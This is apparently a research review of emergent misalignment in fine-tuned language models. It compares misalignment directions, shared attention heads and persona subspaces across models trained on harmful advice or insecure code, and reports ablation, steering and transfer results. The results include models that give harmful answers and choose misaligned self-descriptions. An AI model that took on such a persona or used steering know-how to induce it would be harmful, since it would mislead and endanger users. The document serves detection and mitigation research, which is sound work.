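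Studies of emergent misalignment usually count an answer as misaligned if a language-model judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. An intervention can therefore lower the misalignment rate by making answers incoherent, so researchers have to check coherence separately.

If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, projecting one out of a shift along the other leaves 60% of the shift's length. If the cosines between these models' directions were near 0.8, a 78% or 90% fall in misaligned behaviour suggests that the behaviour depends mostly on the part of the shift the models share, or that the remaining shift is too small to change most answers.

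The models may also share attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. They ranked 368 heads by how far each moved activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas random rankings would put about 0.001 heads there on average. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers when Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of five heads with those of the original model.

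| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one model into another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of their effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only nine questions, but this result is more direct evidence of a shared pathway than similarity between directions is.

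### When the training data look different

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the direction transfers because the advice datasets resemble one another. To measure resemblance, they use the model as it was before the harmful training. They average its activations over the training prompts to get a centre c, and define the distance of a new prompt with activation h as

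distance = 1 − cos(h, c).

The experiment covered 12 combinations of six models and four datasets, using 822 prompts from a public chatbot site. GPT-5.4 scored how evil each answer was. Answers tended to be less evil the farther the prompt was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The scores were first averaged in groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so distance predicts a single answer's score less well than −0.73 suggests.

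The three advice datasets cluster on a plot of distances from the medical dataset in Qwen2.5-32B, and insecure code lies much farther away. Li and colleagues then computed difference-of-means directions for several fine-tuned models. They included harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote some of the advice and tastes as code.

| Original model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
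|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical, financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical, tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical, medical rewritten as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical, tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

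Format seems to matter more than subject. Bad medical advice in a conversational format has more in common with odd musical tastes in that format than with the same advice written as code. Changing the format, in either direction, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a related pattern in behaviour, where misalignment remained substantial when the subject changed but the task stayed the same, and fell sharply when the task changed.

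The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This increase can't come from changing the medical direction. Its cosine with the insecure-code direction is at most 0.10 in absolute value, so the projection removes at most 1% of the medical direction's squared length. The insecure-code direction may overlap with something that helps the model give safe answers. The projection may also disrupt the model more generally, although that should often produce incoherent answers, which don't count as misaligned. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random direction, and the result comes from one model and one layer.

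*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a similar test with a random control. A Qwen2.5-32B model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Removing the direction extracted from that same model reduced this to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing a direction extracted from an insecure-code model did not suppress the behaviour. The failure to transfer has therefore been found in two model families, but the threefold increase in only one.

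### Similarity depends on how one measures it

Drake and Eberstadt also compared directions after whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally along every axis. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and two kinds of training shift them by (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine similarity of these shifts is 99/101, or about 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0. The original shifts were similar only because both were large along the first axis, where activations vary a lot anyway.

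Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. After whitening, the closest pair was insecure code and medical advice, at 0.27. Repeating the insecure-code training with different random seeds gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, far above 0.27. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that each dataset uses a largely distinct direction within a partly shared subspace.

This nearly reverses the ranking one would expect from Li and colleagues' distances. Ordinary cosine similarity is more relevant to projection, because projection removes part of an unwhitened activation. But a high cosine similarity may only mean that both directions include the same high-variance axis.

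Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found more agreement with probes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets, including insecure code, and trained a probe on each model to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Every probe did better than chance on every other model. However, they averaged activations over the answer, so a probe could succeed by recognising harmful text without detecting what caused the model to write it.

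### A common ancestor

Soligo and colleagues compared models that all started from one released checkpoint. Nadaf points out that they therefore found convergence among changes to the same network, not among networks that had learned the same thing independently. The original model could already contain the direction, and similar training could make each copy use it more.

Nadaf looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model wrote a neutral answer, then read it twice, once after a prompt that described its author as reckless and once after a prompt that described the author as cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the differences in activation reflected the description of the author. Nadaf kept the four leading directions for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. The subspaces for different subjects had an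 average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

Nadaf then projected out a subspace of this kind at three layers throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of equal dimension left them at 27.5%. Adding the leading direction to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same length produced none. The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis, but removing only the part perpendicular to that axis also reduced misaligned answers to zero.

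The removal result has a serious limitation, because the model also failed to learn the harmful advice in its training data. The projection may have stopped the model from learning that advice, rather than from generalizing it to other subjects. The random subspace is also a weak control, since it holds only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average.

Removing the subspace after training reduced misalignment by only 36%, much less than Soligo and colleagues achieved with a direction from the misaligned model itself. They removed their direction at every layer, while Nadaf removed the subspace at three, which may explain some of the gap. Fine-tuning may also create or strengthen routes to misalignment outside the original subspace.

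The subspace includes code, so a model can represent reckless authors similarly in code and in medicine. But training on insecure code may not use that representation. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time when Drake and Eberstadt trained it on insecure code with low-rank adapters, and 0.3% of the time when they trained all its weights. They suggest that a limited adapter relies on an existing persona, while full training can learn insecure coding separately. Li and colleagues trained all the weights in their 12 main models, which might have contributed to the unusual insecure-code directions. Full training can't be the whole explanation, because Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code direction came from a model trained with adapters and didn't transfer either.

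Tests on less closely related models give weaker results. Drake and Eberstadt added a direction from fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models to a model that shared only their pretraining. That model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to transfer directions between four unrelated model families. The models had been trained on insecure code, and Syed counted how many of 115 ordinary questions they answered with code or references to insecure code, which is a narrower measure than misalignment.

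Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51. Syed then used regression to map directions from one family's activation space to another's. In six of the 12 pairings, the mapped direction reduced the count by 13 to 46, but random or perpendicular directions reduced it about as much. So there is good evidence for transfer between models with a common starting checkpoint, limited evidence for models that share only pretraining, and no convincing evidence here for unrelated families.

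### The direction read and the direction written

The misalignment direction comes from activations, so it needn't be the direction that fine-tuning adds to the residual stream. The simplest low-rank adapter has rank one. For an input x, it adds

(a·x)b,

where a and b are trained vectors. Whatever the input, the adapter always writes along b. Soligo and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.04 between this written direction and the one they read from activations.

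The two are nearly perpendicular, but a cosine of 0.04 is still larger than expected by chance. Cosines between random directions in 5,120 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√5120, or 0.014, so 0.04 is 2.9 standard deviations above zero. The small overlap may also affect the model's answers, since misaligned answers fell from 17% to 13% when Soligo and colleagues removed the misalignment direction from the adapter's update.

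An MLP in a later layer might respond to b by adding a multiple of the misalignment direction v, which the layers after it use to choose an answer. Projecting out v would then suppress misalignment even if the adapter never wrote along v. Two fine-tuned models could also write along different directions and still both produce v in later layers. If v transfers between them, that would show that both models use v, but not that training changed them in the same way.

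An experiment by Nadaf gives more direct evidence for this distinction than the cosine does. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradients, so that training could not change certain weights along it. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Removing the same subspace from activations during training had eliminated misaligned answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments trained different sets of weights. But preventing a model from writing along a direction evidently doesn't prevent it from using that direction.

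### Dataset distance as a condition of transfer

Soligo and colleagues' results still support the existence of a common, causally important direction in models trained from one checkpoint on harmful advice. Li and colleagues' results show that not every emergently misaligned model shares this direction, but they don't rule out a smaller shared component. The medical, financial and sports datasets share a format, so success on all three is weaker evidence than success on three independent tests would be, and it doesn't predict success on insecure code.

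A transfer study should therefore report the distance between its datasets along with a reference distance, because the raw number is hard to interpret alone. In one layer of Gemma 3, for example, prompts have cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.99, so even very different prompts appear close. The distance between two random halves of the same dataset would provide a reference for the low end. Researchers can measure the distance between datasets before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between training and test prompts in activation space was correlated with how similarly fine-tuning shifted their activations.

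Fine-tuned models can also be misaligned in different ways. In the study by Weckauff and colleagues, models trained on medical, financial or sports advice chose a description of a misaligned AI as the better match for themselves in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned description, although they also gave harmful answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates can have very different profiles. A direction could therefore transfer for dangerous advice but not for deception, and an average misalignment rate would hide the difference.

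Researchers could use Li and colleagues' rewritten datasets to test whether the distance between datasets limits transfer. They could mix medical advice with its code version in several proportions, train a model on each mixture, extract a direction from each model, and remove each direction separately from the model trained on ordinary medical advice. If distance limits transfer, removing the direction should reduce misalignment less as the share of code grows, while removing random directions of comparable size should have little effect at any proportion.
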